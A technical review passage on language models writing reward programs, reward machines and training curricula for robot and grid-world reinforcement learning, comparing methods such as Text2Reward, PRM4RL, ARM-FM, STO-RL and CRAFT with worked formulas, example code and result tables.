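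- the task, in a sentence such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters";
- a request to explain step by step what the task means, and then to write the function with comments.

An expert writes the description of the environment once per simulator, and it replaces the source code that Eureka uses. Xie and colleagues chose to write it as Python classes because this format is compact and language models are trained on a lot of similar code. The description also determines which completion conditions the model can write. Here it includes a function that checks whether the gripper is holding an object, so GPT-4 can test for a grasp in one line. Without this function, GPT-4 would have to infer the grasp from positions.

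*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, argues that reward programs in general shift much of the difficulty to dividing up the task, choosing the right features and getting reliable access to the state. If the available variables leave out something important, the program can run exactly as written and still reward the wrong behaviour.

Xie and colleagues ran some of their experiments with an example in the prompt. They chose it from a pool of tasks with tested reward programs, using an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, to select the task whose description was most similar to the new one. They added only one example because the prompt had limited room, and they removed the expert's program for the new task so that GPT-4 couldn't copy it.

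An interpreter runs each program GPT-4 writes. If the program crashes, for instance because it subtracts two arrays of different shapes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again. This reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. But the check catches only errors that stop the program, so it would have missed the backwards sign in Eureka's first draft.

Mistakes of that kind show up only in the trained agent's behaviour, so Text2Reward has a second loop in which a person watches videos of the agent. In one case, the task was to put cube A on cube B and let go. The person saw the video and the learning curve but not the code, and reported after the first round of training that the robot stacked the cube without releasing it. GPT-4 then revised the program to subtract 3 points while the gripper still held a cube that was already in place.

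### Stages in the comments, a sum in the code

As with Pick Cube, GPT-4 wrote conditions for Lift Cube when it had seen an example and a plain sum when it had not. Both prompts included the hint about staged rewards, and Xie and colleagues remark that instructing GPT-4 to use stages was not enough.

GPT-4 did not fail to think of the stages. In the Lift Cube program it wrote without an example, the comments read "Stage 1: Approach the cube", "Stage 2: Grasp the cube" and "Stage 3: Lift the cube", and a fourth covers holding the cube at the right height. But the code underneath computes

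score = −0.4d + 0.2g − 0.4u

where d is again the distance from gripper to cube, g is 1 during a grasp and 0 otherwise, and u is how far the cube is from the target height. (This leaves out a penalty for large movements and a tiny bonus for going above the target.) The lifting term counts from the first step, whether or not the gripper holds anything. Lifting the cube all the way adds only about 0.07, roughly a third of what the grasp is worth.

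With an example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a program that gives 5 at success and otherwise

score = [1 − tanh(5d)] + g × (1 + [1 − tanh(5u)])

Lifting now counts only during a grasp. It raises the score from about 2.24 to 3, and success raises it to 5. Both programs use the same plan, and the example supplied a way to turn that plan into conditions.

GPT-4 also copied details from its examples. Its reward for opening a cabinet drawer starts from a stage score of −10, then adds 2 when the gripper is near the handle and 8 when the drawer is open. The −10 and the formula for approaching the handle match the expert's reward for pushing a chair almost line by line, so that reward was presumably the example.

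A stage borrowed from an example program sometimes made learning worse. In the faucet-turning task, the program written with an example rewards turning the handle only while the gripper grasps it, but a robot can also turn the handle by pushing it from one side. The program written without an example does not require a grasp, and agents learned better from it. A completion condition always contains an assumption about how to do the task, and in this case it was wrong to assume that the robot had to grasp the handle.

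Human feedback helped less on tasks where the first draft was poor. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might first generate the stage rewards and then add the denser terms interactively. They left this for future work and expected later models to need less help with staging.

### PRM4RL: the stages first, then the progress

Zhang and colleagues' method, PRM4RL, follows nearly that order but needs only one reply from the model and no human feedback. The model, GPT-4o, writes a list of stages, then a function that identifies the current stage, and then a progress function. It does not write the reward formula, which is the same for every task.

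The prompt again describes the environment as Python classes, but its instructions are far more specific than a hint about staged rewards. They divide the work into three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the task into stages and names each one with a verb and a noun, such as "grasp object".
2. It decides when each stage is complete and turns these conditions into a function that returns the number of the current stage. The prompt suggests typical tests. A "move" stage is complete when a distance falls below a threshold, and a "grasp" stage when the object is higher than it was at the start.
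3. For each stage, it writes a measure of progress that runs from 0 to 1. The progress of the whole task is the number of completed stages plus the progress in the current one.

GPT-4o writes its reasoning in the program's comments. For example, it might write a comment on how to tell that the gripper has reached the object, then the line of code that tests for it. Zhang and colleagues adapted this method from earlier work on having language models reason through programs. It lets a single reply contain both the plan and the working code.

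The following short example program rewards a robot for picking up a cube and moving it to a goal. As before, `d` is the distance from gripper to cube and `e` is the distance from cube to goal, in metres. `lift` is the height of the cube above the table, and the simulator saves `d_start` and `e_start` at the start of the episode.

```python
plan_list = ["move to cube", "grasp cube", "move to goal"]

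def stage(s):
    # "move to cube" is complete once the gripper is within 5 cm
    if s.d > 0.05:
        return 0
    # "grasp cube" is complete once the cube is 2 cm off the table
    elif s.lift < 0.02:
        return 1
    else:
        return 2

def progress(s):
    k = stage(s)
    if k == 0:
        part = 1 - s.d / s.d_start
    elif k == 1:
        part = s.lift / 0.02
    elif s.e > 0.07:
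        part = 1 - s.e / s.e_start
    else:
        part = 1              # the cube is at the goal
    return k + max(0, min(1, part))
```

If the gripper starts 0.3 m from the cube and the cube starts 0.3 m from the goal, the program gives these values:

| Moment | Current stage | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | move to cube | 0 |
| Gripper 0.15 m from the cube | move to cube | 0.5 |
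| Gripper at the cube | grasp cube | 1 |
| Cube 1 cm off the table | grasp cube | 1.5 |
| Cube in the gripper, 0.15 m from the goal | move to goal | 2.5 |
| Cube back on the table, 0.15 m from the gripper | move to cube | 0.5 |
| Cube at the goal | move to goal | 3 |

PRM4RL uses the progress as the potential Φ from the previous section, so the agent receives

reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus at success

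With γ = 0.99, moving the gripper from 0.15 m to 0.12 m from the cube raises the progress from 0.5 to 0.6 and gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094. Dropping the cube halfway to the goal gives a reward of about −2. The shaping theorem applies because the stage, and therefore the progress, depends only on the current state.

When γ is small, the agent can receive a negative reward even while making progress. Zhang and colleagues used γ = 0.8 with one of their two learning algorithms. At that value, carrying the cube in the right direction, from 2.5 to 2.6, gives 0.8 × 2.6 − 2.5 = −0.42. The agent still has a reason to move because standing still at 2.5 gives −0.5.

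Zhang and colleagues' sample program for a pick-and-place task also has this layout, but it contains mistakes. In the first stage, it calculates the "initial" distance from the gripper's current position to the object's starting position. Until the object moves, this equals the current distance, so the progress stays at 0 however close the gripper gets. In the carrying stage, it divides the remaining distance by the distance the object has moved. When the object is 1 cm from where it started and 30 cm from the goal, the progress is 2 + (1 − 30/1) = −27. At the end of the last of its four stages, the function returns 1, although the rule in the prompt gives 4.

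These errors would not crash the program, and the best policy should stay the same, but the agent would receive a large penalty for picking up the object, which can slow its learning. Zhang and colleagues report high success rates, so their agents either learned despite such errors or trained on better programs than the published one.

The stage names are also used as input to the policy. A sentence encoder turns the name of the current stage into a vector, so the policy doesn't have to work out the stage from the positions. Zhang and colleagues fixed the pattern of verb and noun because short names of this kind recur across tasks, and they found that policies given the stage names did better on tasks they hadn't been trained on. Because a function identifies the current stage, the system doesn't have to call a language model at every step to find out which part of the plan the agent is in,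 as some earlier systems did.

### Counting visits instead of scoring progress

*Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) had also used a language model to write progress functions, but relied less on the model's numbers. The prompt contains a one-sentence task description, a list of the simulator's variables and a small library of helper functions, which a person writes once for a whole group of tasks. One helper, for example, computes the distance between two points. The model returns a function that gives one number for each sub-task, along with a flag for whether that number should go up or down. For a task in which two robot hands must turn a cup, one number measures how well the hands grip the handles and the other measures how far the cup has turned.

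Sarukkai and colleagues use these numbers only to sort states into bins. They don't add them up to form the reward, because small errors in a dense reward can ruin training and language models are unreliable at choosing numerical scales. Instead, the agent gets the task's sparse reward plus a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is how often it has visited the current bin. If the bonus is 1 on the first visit, it is 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth.

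This makes a mistake in the progress function less serious. If the model gets the scale of a sub-task wrong, the bins are too coarse or too fine, but no state gets a permanently inflated reward. The bonus for staying in one place also fades, so the agent has less incentive to wait halfway, which was a problem with the Pick Cube program. Later sub-tasks have finer bins, so the agent finds more new bins as it gets closer to the goal.

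A fixed procedure produces the bins, so the language model has few numbers to get right. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore needed only four candidate programs per task, compared with 80 in a Eureka search.

### InterEvolve: separate searches for structure and numbers

Testing even four candidates takes four training runs, and Xie and colleagues needed up to ten hours to train a single policy on the harder tasks. Several groups have looked for feedback that requires less training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, describes a system called CARD that revises reward code based on the agent's recorded behaviour, without a new training run for every revision.

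Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *InterEvolve*, went further and removed training from the loop. They used a humanoid robot and kept its controller fixed, since it had already learned to walk, push, lift and carry. The related systems they mention include ROSETTA, which builds multi-stage reward programs from preferences people express in ordinary language, and the Reward Design Agent, which searches over reward designs but, like Eureka, has to train a policy for each one.

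A fixed controller can respond to a new reward because it takes an extra input, a vector that selects its behaviour. The reward code scores about 50,000 stored snapshots of the robot and the object, each with its own vector. The controller then receives an average of these vectors, weighted toward the high-scoring snapshots. If the code gives high scores to snapshots in which the robot holds a box at chest height, the average vector directs the controller toward that state. The method works only for behaviour the controller is already capable of, and Xu and colleagues had the most trouble with kicking, which was rare in the controller's training.

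An InterEvolve program is a list of stages. Each stage holds a piece of reward code and a completion condition, and the program also has a set of adjustable constants. One of the finished programs makes the robot put a box on a table and let go. During its first stage, the score is

1.46 × height × contact + 0.44 × speed towards the target − 0.21 × speed

where "height" climbs from 0 to 1 as the box rises past 0.85 m and "contact" is close to 1 when a hand is on the box. The stage ends when the box is within about 0.2 m of its target. The score in the second stage is

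1.58 × (1 − contact) − 0.31 × speed of the box − 1.96 × speed of the robot

so the robot should now take its hands away and stand still. Touching the box raises the score in the first stage and lowers it in the second, so no single weight on contact would work for the whole task.

The first formula multiplies height by contact because a term for height alone would reward any snapshot with the box in the air, even if nobody is holding it. The Pick Cube program multiplies placement by the grasp for the same reason. Xu and colleagues found the product of height and contact in every successful program that involved lifting.

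A later stage doesn't have to score higher than an earlier one, as it does in the rewards of Mu and colleagues. Only one stage is active at a time and the controller doesn't learn from the scores, so a higher score in the first stage can't lead it to stay there. The controller can still get stuck in that stage if the completion condition is too strict.

The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes and revises the structure of the program. Its prompt starts by asking for "a staged reward that teaches a frozen humanoid policy" a skill. It lists the variables the code may use, limits programs to between one and three stages, and defines the success criteria, which the model cannot change. Early rounds call for different numbers of stages and ways of dividing the task. In the middle rounds, the division stays the same while the terms within each stage vary, and the last rounds allow only small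 changes.

After each round, the model receives a report that includes how long each stage lasted and how the object's height, its distance from the target and the robot's grip changed during it. In one example, the first stage lasted only 0.66 of 14 seconds because its completion condition was met almost immediately. The prompt instructs the model to find the stage that caused the failure and "change only that stage". At least one proposal per round must also combine a stage from one earlier program with a stage from another. These edits are practical only because each stage has its own reward and ending, whereas changing one term in a weighted sum can upset the balance of all the others.

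The model also suggests a starting value and a permitted range for each constant, and a numerical optimiser called CMA-ES then tunes the constants. It draws several sets of values at random, tests them in simulation and then draws new sets closer to the ones that did best. For each program, it tests four sets in each of three rounds, and every test uses 16 different starting positions, which makes 4 × 3 × 16 = 192 simulated attempts. InterEvolve compares the program with others only after this tuning, because a sensible division into stages can fail when a single threshold is wrong, and the search might otherwise discard it. Success rates fell sharply when Xu and colleagues skipped the tuning.

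The best new program is then tested against the current best on 64 other starting positions, three times each, and replaces the current best only if the improvement is larger than the random variation between runs. Each round takes the language model one or two minutes and the simulator 16 to 34 minutes. The final program goes into a library, which the model receives in full when it starts a new task. With eight tasks, the library is only about 28 kilobytes of text.

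PRM4RL recomputes the stage at every step, so when the robot drops the cube, the program returns to "move to cube". An InterEvolve program stays in a stage until the completion condition holds and then moves on. If the box falls off the table after the second stage of the program above has begun, nothing in that stage rewards picking it up again. Xu and colleagues allow a completion condition to send the program back to an earlier stage, but the language model has to write a condition that does this.

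## How can a reward keep track of the order of the stages?

PRM4RL works out the current stage from the state at every step, so it relies on the state to show what the agent has already done. Many states don't show this. If the state lists only what an agent is holding and whether a door is open, an agent that used a key and then put it down is in the same state as an agent that found the door already open.

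In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured how much the missing history matters. The task was to reach a triangle and then a circle in a grid world where a shape looks the same before and after the agent visits it. A vision-language model received the images from successful episodes in shuffled order and estimated how much of the task was complete in each one. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order. The correlation rose to 0.88 when visited shapes turned yellow, and to 0.99 when the researchers instead split each episode at the moment the agent reached the triangle and had the model rate the two parts separately. The model was the same throughout, so most of the original error came from information missing from the images.

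### States, events and rewards

A reward machine keeps this history outside the environment, as in the coffee errand described earlier. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, define it by seven parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the machine state at the start of an episode;
- Σ, a finite set of events;
- L, the labelling function, which turns the environment's state and the agent's action into an event;
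- δ, the transition function, which gives the next machine state for each machine state and event;
- R, the reward for each move;
- F, the machine states in which the task is complete.

One of their tasks is DoorKey, in which an agent on a grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. GPT-4o wrote this machine for it (the state names here replace its numbers):

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
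|---|---|---|---|
| No key | The agent is holding a key | Has key | 0.2 |
| Has key | The agent is not holding a key | No key | −0.2 |
| Has key | A door is open | Door open | 0.3 |
| Door open | The agent is on the green square | Finished | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine in the same state and gives no reward. If the agent picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again and opens the door, it receives 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. It can then drop the key without a penalty, because the "door open" state has no rule about keys. Reaching the square adds 1, for a total of 1.5, and the environment adds its own reward for success.

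The labelling function consists of four short Python functions, one per event. The door function checks whether the grid contains an open door, not whether the agent has just opened one. If the door were open from the start, the agent would collect the 0.3 right after picking up the key. This isn't a problem in DoorKey, because the door starts locked, but the order in the table is reliable only if the tests for each event are reliable.

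The finite set of states also limits how much a machine can store. As Parac and Ardon note, it can't count without a limit, so it couldn't check that an agent rang a bell exactly as many times as it had knocked if the number of knocks had no upper bound.

### Why the policy needs the machine state

In the coffee errand, the policy received the machine state so that the agent could act differently before and after it had the coffee. The machine state also matters for learning. Suppose an agent must pull a lever at the left end of a corridor before it leaves through an exit at the right end, and pulling the lever changes nothing the agent can observe. Without the machine state, the agent's estimate of future reward halfway along the corridor mixes the case where it has pulled the lever and will get a reward for leaving with the case where it hasn't and will get none.

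The alternative is a recurrent policy, a network that carries information forward from earlier observations and has to learn what to remember. Parac and Ardon used recurrent policies for agents that trained without a machine. On the task "red triangle, then green triangle, then blue triangle", these agents had success rates between 14% and 31%, compared with 100% for agents with a machine, over five training runs each. The machine also gave its agents a different reward, so memory alone does not explain the gap.

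### Machines written by language models

Until recently, experts wrote most reward machines by hand or had an algorithm infer them from the rewards an agent received. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) used a language model to speed up that inference. They prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer as an expert in American traffic rules and turned its advice into an automaton, which has states and transitions like a reward machine but no rewards. The automaton marks which sequences of events might lead to a reward. Their algorithm then looks for the smallest reward machine that fits both the automaton and the rewards observed so far.

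If the agent earns a reward for a sequence that the automaton rules out, GPT-3.5-Turbo receives that sequence as a counterexample and writes a new automaton. After a fixed number of attempts, the algorithm continues without an automaton. In two small case studies with a simulated car, learning converged about 30% faster with the automaton than without it, over five runs.

In ARM-FM, the language model writes the whole reward machine before training starts. One copy of the model, the generator, receives a description of the task and proposes a machine with as few states as possible. A second copy, the critic, checks it against a list of requirements. For example, progress should bring a reward, setbacks should bring a penalty or nothing, and the agent should be able to reach every state. The generator then revises the machine. For DoorKey, this took three rounds. A similar pair of prompts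 produces the labelling functions. This time, the critic checks that every event in the machine has a function and that the code uses only variables that exist in the simulator.

The model also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". The policy receives this instruction as a vector, as it does with PRM4RL's stage names. The vector for "pick up a red key" is similar, so the policy can reuse what it has learned, which it could not do if it received only a state number.

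GPT-4o needed human help on some tasks. In one MiniGrid task, its first machine had no transition for an agent that drops the key. In another, it gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for passing through doors. On the robot tasks, agents learned to grasp the object and then not move it, so a person rescaled the rewards. In that last case only the reward values were wrong, not the list of events, which fits the earlier finding that language models are better at naming the steps of a task than at deciding how much to reward each one.

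### ARM-FM's results

Creus Castanver and colleagues tested the method in four sets of environments, with three training runs for each result.

In MiniGrid, which includes DoorKey, agents with a machine earned more reward at every grid size than the same learning algorithm without a machine, the same algorithm with a bonus for unfamiliar states, and a language model that chose the actions itself. On three harder tasks, such as one with two keys and two doors, only the agents with a machine made any progress, and they earned close to the maximum reward.

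In Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. Agents trained with a machine learned the whole sequence within 10 million steps, while agents rewarded only for the diamond barely progressed. The published listing of this machine mistakenly attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to the move out of the first state, which only wood can trigger. An agent trained on that listing would get 0.25 for the wood and nothing more from the machine, so the experiment presumably used a corrected version.

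On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, agents with a machine succeeded more often than agents with a sparse reward on most of the five tasks.

Nearly all of these comparisons are with a sparse reward. Meta-World supplies a dense reward for each task, but Creus Castanver and colleagues replaced it with a sparse one, so their experiment doesn't show whether the machine is better than a good single reward. In MiniGrid, they did test one dense single reward, which measured how well the current image matched a description of the goal according to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Agents learned nothing from it, but it was a weak baseline because CLIP probably can't interpret MiniGrid's abstract pictures.

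The results also don't show how much the machine's memory contributes. In DoorKey, a program could usually work out the machine state from what the agent is holding and whether the door is open, so the extra rewards are the more likely reason for the improvement.

An experiment in XLand-MiniGrid, where researchers can generate large numbers of grid tasks, tested the effects of the machine's rewards and instructions separately. A single agent trained on up to ten tasks at once, with machines drawn from a larger test of 1,000 generated machines. As the number of tasks grew, performance collapsed for agents given neither rewards nor instructions and dropped quickly for those given only the instructions. Agents given only the rewards could learn several tasks but struggled because they had no information about the current sub-goal. Only agents given both kept a high success rate on ten tasks.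 In a separate demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third, made up of familiar sub-goals, without further training.

Creus Castanver and colleagues also argue that their machines preserve the best policy of the original task. Their proof requires that no loop through the machine has a positive total reward, and that the final reward exceeds anything an agent can collect without finishing. In DoorKey, picking up and dropping the key gives a total of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop's total is slightly positive, but repeating it forever yields only about 0.1.

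The Meta-World machine, however, does not meet the first requirement. It gives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it. Dropping the object subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its first state, so the agent gains 0.2 each time it approaches, grasps and drops the object. A penalty of 0.6 for dropping the object would reduce this gain to zero.

### STO-RL: using the order as a potential

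*STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of the stages without a reward machine. Its agents learn offline, using only a fixed set of recorded attempts. A language model, ChatGPT 5.0 by default, receives a map of a maze and divides the open cells into an ordered list of sub-tasks. Each cell belongs to exactly one sub-task, so the agent's position determines the stage k.

The order then becomes a potential,

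Φ(s, t) = −(t/T) × (1/k)

where t is the current step and T is the maximum number of steps. As in ordinary potential-based shaping, each recorded step receives an extra γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t). Take T = 100 and γ = 0.991, the values for the simplest mazes. At step 20 in the first stage, the potential is −0.2. If the agent is still in that stage one step later, the extra reward is 0.991 × (−0.21) + 0.2, or about −0.008. If it has moved to the second stage, the potential is −0.105 and the extra reward is about 0.096.

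This potential is not zero when an episode ends, so it leaves the kind of remainder Grześ warned about. Gu and colleagues use this remainder. When γ is greater than (T − 1)/T, it lowers the return of a slow success more than that of a quick one, and the discounted goal reward already ranks quick successes above slow ones.

On two grid tasks, every method found the shortest path in all 100 test attempts, including implicit Q-learning (IQL), the algorithm that STO-RL builds on, with the sparse reward alone. STO-RL only got there in fewer training iterations. The differences were larger in two mazes where the agent pushes a ball with continuous forces:

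| Method | Success rate, U-shaped maze | Success rate, medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts | 49% | 51% |
| IQL with the sparse reward | 24% | 17% |
| Imitation of the recorded actions, with ChatGPT's stages as input | 21% | 58% |
| HIQL, which learns its own sub-goals | 47% | 38% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

The comparison with plain IQL is the most informative because the learning algorithm is the same and only the reward differs, but plain IQL's reward is again sparse. In the medium maze, imitation and STO-RL differed by only three successes in 100 attempts, which could easily be chance, although STO-RL's attempts were about 26 steps shorter on average.

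ChatGPT's plan for the medium maze was partly wrong. The third of its four stages is a dead-end corridor in the upper right, and the route to the goal runs directly from the second stage to the fourth. Plans from three other language models also gave competitive success rates, even though one contained a similar mistake. Such errors have limited effect because the reward uses the order only as a potential, so an agent that leaves the dead end loses the reward it gained by entering.

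STO-RL can't handle the lever and the exit, though, because the agent crosses the middle of the corridor once before pulling the lever and once after, and each cell can belong to only one stage.

### Tasks with more than one valid order

Gu and colleagues assume that every successful attempt passes through the same sub-goals in the same order. One of their grid tasks breaks this assumption. It has four rooms, and the agent can get from the first to the last through either of the other two. ChatGPT put both middle rooms into one stage, which allows both routes but gives no reward for progress within that stage.

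A fixed order does no harm when the task enforces it, as in DoorKey, where the agent can't open the door without the key. But if the designer adds an order that the task doesn't need, the agent may have to take a longer route. Suppose an agent on a line needs iron, which is 2 steps to its left, and wood, which is 10 steps to its right, and must bring both to a factory 2 steps beyond the wood. Getting the iron first takes 2 + 12 + 2 = 16 steps. If the reward machine requires wood first, the shortest route is 10 + 12 + 14 = 36 steps, and the agent gets no credit for picking up the iron early.

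In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of reward machine. The strictest follows one fixed sequence of steps. The next follows a partial-order plan, which fixes the order of two steps only when one depends on the other. The most permissive accepts every partial-order plan for the task, including plans with different steps. They proved that if all three machines give their reward only at the end, the best policy under a more permissive machine is never worse than the best policy under a stricter one, because the more permissive machine accepts any behaviour the stricter one does.

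A planning algorithm produced these machines, without a language model. In one task, an agent on a 41 × 41 grid had to get gold or a gem. It could reach the gold over an iron bridge or a rope bridge, or make an axe and mine the gem. From one starting point, the agent with the most permissive machine chose the gem and finished in 60 steps, the same as an agent whose machine allowed only the gem. An agent restricted to the rope bridge needed 63 steps, and one restricted to the iron bridge still couldn't complete the task after 10 million training steps.

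However, agents learned more slowly with the most permissive machines, especially on the gold-or-gem task. A machine that allows more orders usually needs more states, and the agent has to learn what to do in each. In one of Parac and Ardon's tasks, for example, the agent must visit two red objects, then two blue ones, then two green ones. One fixed sequence needs 7 states, counting the start. Allowing either order within each colour needs 10, and allowing the six objects in any order would need 64.

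Agents with a machine designed by experts solved this task in 98% of attempts, while agents without a machine almost never did. In a separate test on all the tasks, a language model wrote small machines for the independent parts of each task and combined them. The combined machine was equivalent to the experts' machine in 114 of 120 runs.

A system can also start with an order that is too strict and relax it later. In the second case study of Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues, the car could take several routes to its destination, but the automaton from GPT-3.5-Turbo required it to pass through one intersection. When the car earned a reward without doing so, GPT-3.5-Turbo received that episode as a counterexample and dropped the intersection from the automaton. This correction was possible because the environment already rewarded the car for arriving by any route. If the reward comes only from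 the generated automaton, an agent that takes a valid but unlisted route gets no reward, and nothing in training shows that the automaton is too strict.

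## What changes when each stage is trained separately?

With a reward machine, the agent still learns the whole task in one training run. A language model can also divide the training itself by writing a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that leads up to the target task, each with its own reward function. Training on each new task starts from the policy learned on the previous one.

When each stage is trained separately, each reward function in principle has to cover only one part of the task, but later reward functions often repeat parts of earlier ones because a policy that trains only on placing an object can forget how to reach for it.

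### How CRAFT trains a team of robots

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to tasks for two robots. In one task, two arms on opposite sides of a table lift a pot by its handles and keep it level. In another, two four-legged robots pass through a narrow gate without colliding. In a third, one robot climbs a seesaw while its partner steadies it. GPT-4o writes the curriculum and the rewards, and o4-mini, which also accepts images, evaluates the trained robots.

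1. **Planning.** GPT-4o writes three candidate curricula of at most five tasks each, then receives all three and merges them. For the pot, one candidate began by moving the grippers close to the handles, while another also turned them to the right angle. One candidate split the lift into two tasks, halfway and full height, and another treated it as one. Every task description has to use variables from the simulator, such as the distance from each gripper to its handle.
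2. **Writing the reward.** For each task, GPT-4o receives the description, some helper functions, an example reward and the reward code from earlier tasks. The prompt suggests giving the current task the most weight but keeping terms from past tasks.
3. **Training.** Both robots use the same policy, which starts from the weights learned on the previous task.
4. **Judging.** The judge, o4-mini, receives snapshots of an attempt and a list of positions over time. It answers "success" or "failure", gives reasons, and checks whether the robots have forgotten an earlier task.
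5. **Repairing.** After a failure, o4-mini receives a plot of how each part of the reward changed during training and suggests changes, such as more weight on lifting the pot. GPT-4o rewrites the reward and a new policy trains with it. This happens up to three times per task.

If all three repairs fail, a language model picks the best of the four policies and the curriculum moves on. A curriculum of five tasks could therefore take up to 20 training runs.

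### The judge's record

Choi and colleagues compared the judge's answers with the true outcome in 35 attempts at the final tasks.

| | Judge answered "success" | Judge answered "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Robots succeeded | 7 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) |
| Robots failed | 0 (false positives) | 23 (true negatives) |

The judge was right 30 times out of 35 (86%). It recognised all 23 failures but only 7 of the 12 successes. This breakdown is more informative than the overall score, because a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 66%.

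A false negative wastes time because CRAFT repairs a reward that was already good enough and trains another policy, though it keeps the rejected policy and can still choose it later. A false positive does more damage because the curriculum moves on with robots that haven't learned the task. Every later task then starts from that policy, and CRAFT never returns to an earlier task.

The absence of false positives is encouraging, but with only 23 failures, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 12% (at 95% confidence). The test also covered only final tasks, and the judge may be more lenient on intermediate ones. In a published example from the seesaw, the prompt includes an instruction not to "be too strict" because the task isn't the final goal. The description required one robot to stop at a height of 1.0 m, but the judge answered "success" when the robot ended at 0.42 m.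 That may have been sensible, since the start of the seesaw seems to be lower than the description implied, but the judge was not simply applying the written completion condition.

### Choosing between rewards instead of repairing them

CRAFT builds on *CurricuLLM* (Ryu, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which has no repair step. In *CurricuLLM*, GPT-4-turbo writes several reward programs for each task, usually no more than five. The system trains a separate policy with each program, starting from the best policy for the previous task. The language model then uses statistics from the policies' attempts to choose the best one, so the system doesn't need a numerical measure of success for every intermediate task.

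In one experiment, a humanoid robot had to follow commands to walk or run forwards, backwards or sideways at up to 2 m/s. The curriculum started with a limit of 0.5 m/s, then raised it to 1 m/s and finally 2 m/s. The first two stages are easier versions of the whole task, unlike reaching and grasping, which are each only part of a task.

The published example of the model's choice is not entirely convincing. Of the four policies trained on the 0.5 m/s task, one lasted only four steps. From the other three, GPT-4-turbo chose one whose average velocity was about 0.32 m/s away from the average command, although another was only about 0.17 m/s away. Averages over a whole attempt are a crude measure, but they were the evidence the model had.

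The final policy still came close to one trained with a reward written by people. Its average tracking error was 0.46 m/s, compared with 0.41 m/s for the policy trained with the human-written reward. In separate tests with a robot arm and a maze, Ryu and colleagues found that success rates varied widely depending on the quality of the curriculum.

Some generated curricula don't run. *AURA* (Zhu, Tanaka and Hong, 2025) addresses this by having language models fill in structured files instead of writing training code directly. Each stage has files for its reward, training settings and the random variation in the simulator. A program checks these files before training starts. After each stage, another language model reads the results and can adjust the next stage or stop training.

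In 100 trials, 99% of AURA's curricula passed the checks and started training, compared with 31% for CurricuLLM. Without a database of earlier curricula, AURA's figure fell to 38%. These percentages don't measure whether the robot learns, and CurricuLLM's trials used a different robot. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) divides the work similarly for automated driving, with some models analysing the current training goal and others writing the reward and curriculum for the next stage.

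### LEACL: easier tasks instead of graded rewards

CRAFT, CurricuLLM and AURA have language models write graded rewards. *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a sparse reward for completing the current sub-task and changes task difficulty.

The language model, GPT-4o mini, splits the target task into sub-tasks and writes each one in a formal planning language. For each sub-task, it then writes a function that produces variants and ranks some of them by difficulty. For opening a drawer, the variants might require the robot to open it 25%, 50% or 100%. An existing automatic curriculum algorithm chooses which variants to train on as the agent improves. The easy variants serve the same purpose as a graded reward, because an untrained agent can complete them by chance.

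Heravi and colleagues tested this on five simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs per method. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Open drawer | Bowl on plate | Ketchup in basket | Stove and moka pot | Mug in microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward for the whole task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sub-tasks without easier variants | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 8.2% | 0% |
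| Sub-tasks with hand-written dense rewards | 99.4% | 71.0% | 29.8% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Sub-tasks and variants designed by people | 99.8% | 96.0% | 86.3% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| LEACL | 99.8% | 90.7% | 89.4% | 60.6% | 75.9% |

The second row shows that splitting a task is not enough by itself. Even when people define the sub-tasks, an agent that has reached a drawer can still fail to find the handle by trial and error.

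The comparison with dense rewards probably favours LEACL somewhat. Heravi and colleagues wrote the dense rewards themselves, and they had tuned the learning algorithm's settings on tasks with sparse rewards. Results with dense rewards also varied greatly between runs. Still, the gap on the last three tasks is large, and they found that a reward that worked for lifting a bowl could be unsuitable for a ketchup bottle.

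LEACL still needs people to supply the full set of tests that the planning language can use, such as whether the gripper is holding an object or how far a drawer is open.

### Forgetting earlier stages

A policy network uses the same weights for every stage, so an update that improves placing can make reaching worse. The risk is greatest if training on placing starts with the cube already in the gripper, because the agent then never practises reaching. CRAFT's curricula can't change the starting positions, so its robots must still reach the pot before lifting it.

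CRAFT and CurricuLLM also keep terms from earlier tasks in the reward, so by the end of the curriculum the reward may look much like a single reward for the whole task. The order of training still matters, since robots trained from scratch on CRAFT's final rewards did much worse than robots that went through the curriculum.

Performance can also fall when a later stage adds new actions. In *Learning to Play Blackjack* (Alasti, Celik and colleagues, 2025), a language model introduced the game's actions over seven stages. The best win rate in any run rose from 42.2% with only "hit" and "stand" to 49.4% at the fourth stage, then fell to 44.6% once all six actions were available. The agent could still have played as it did at the fourth stage, so the extra actions seem to have led it to a worse policy.

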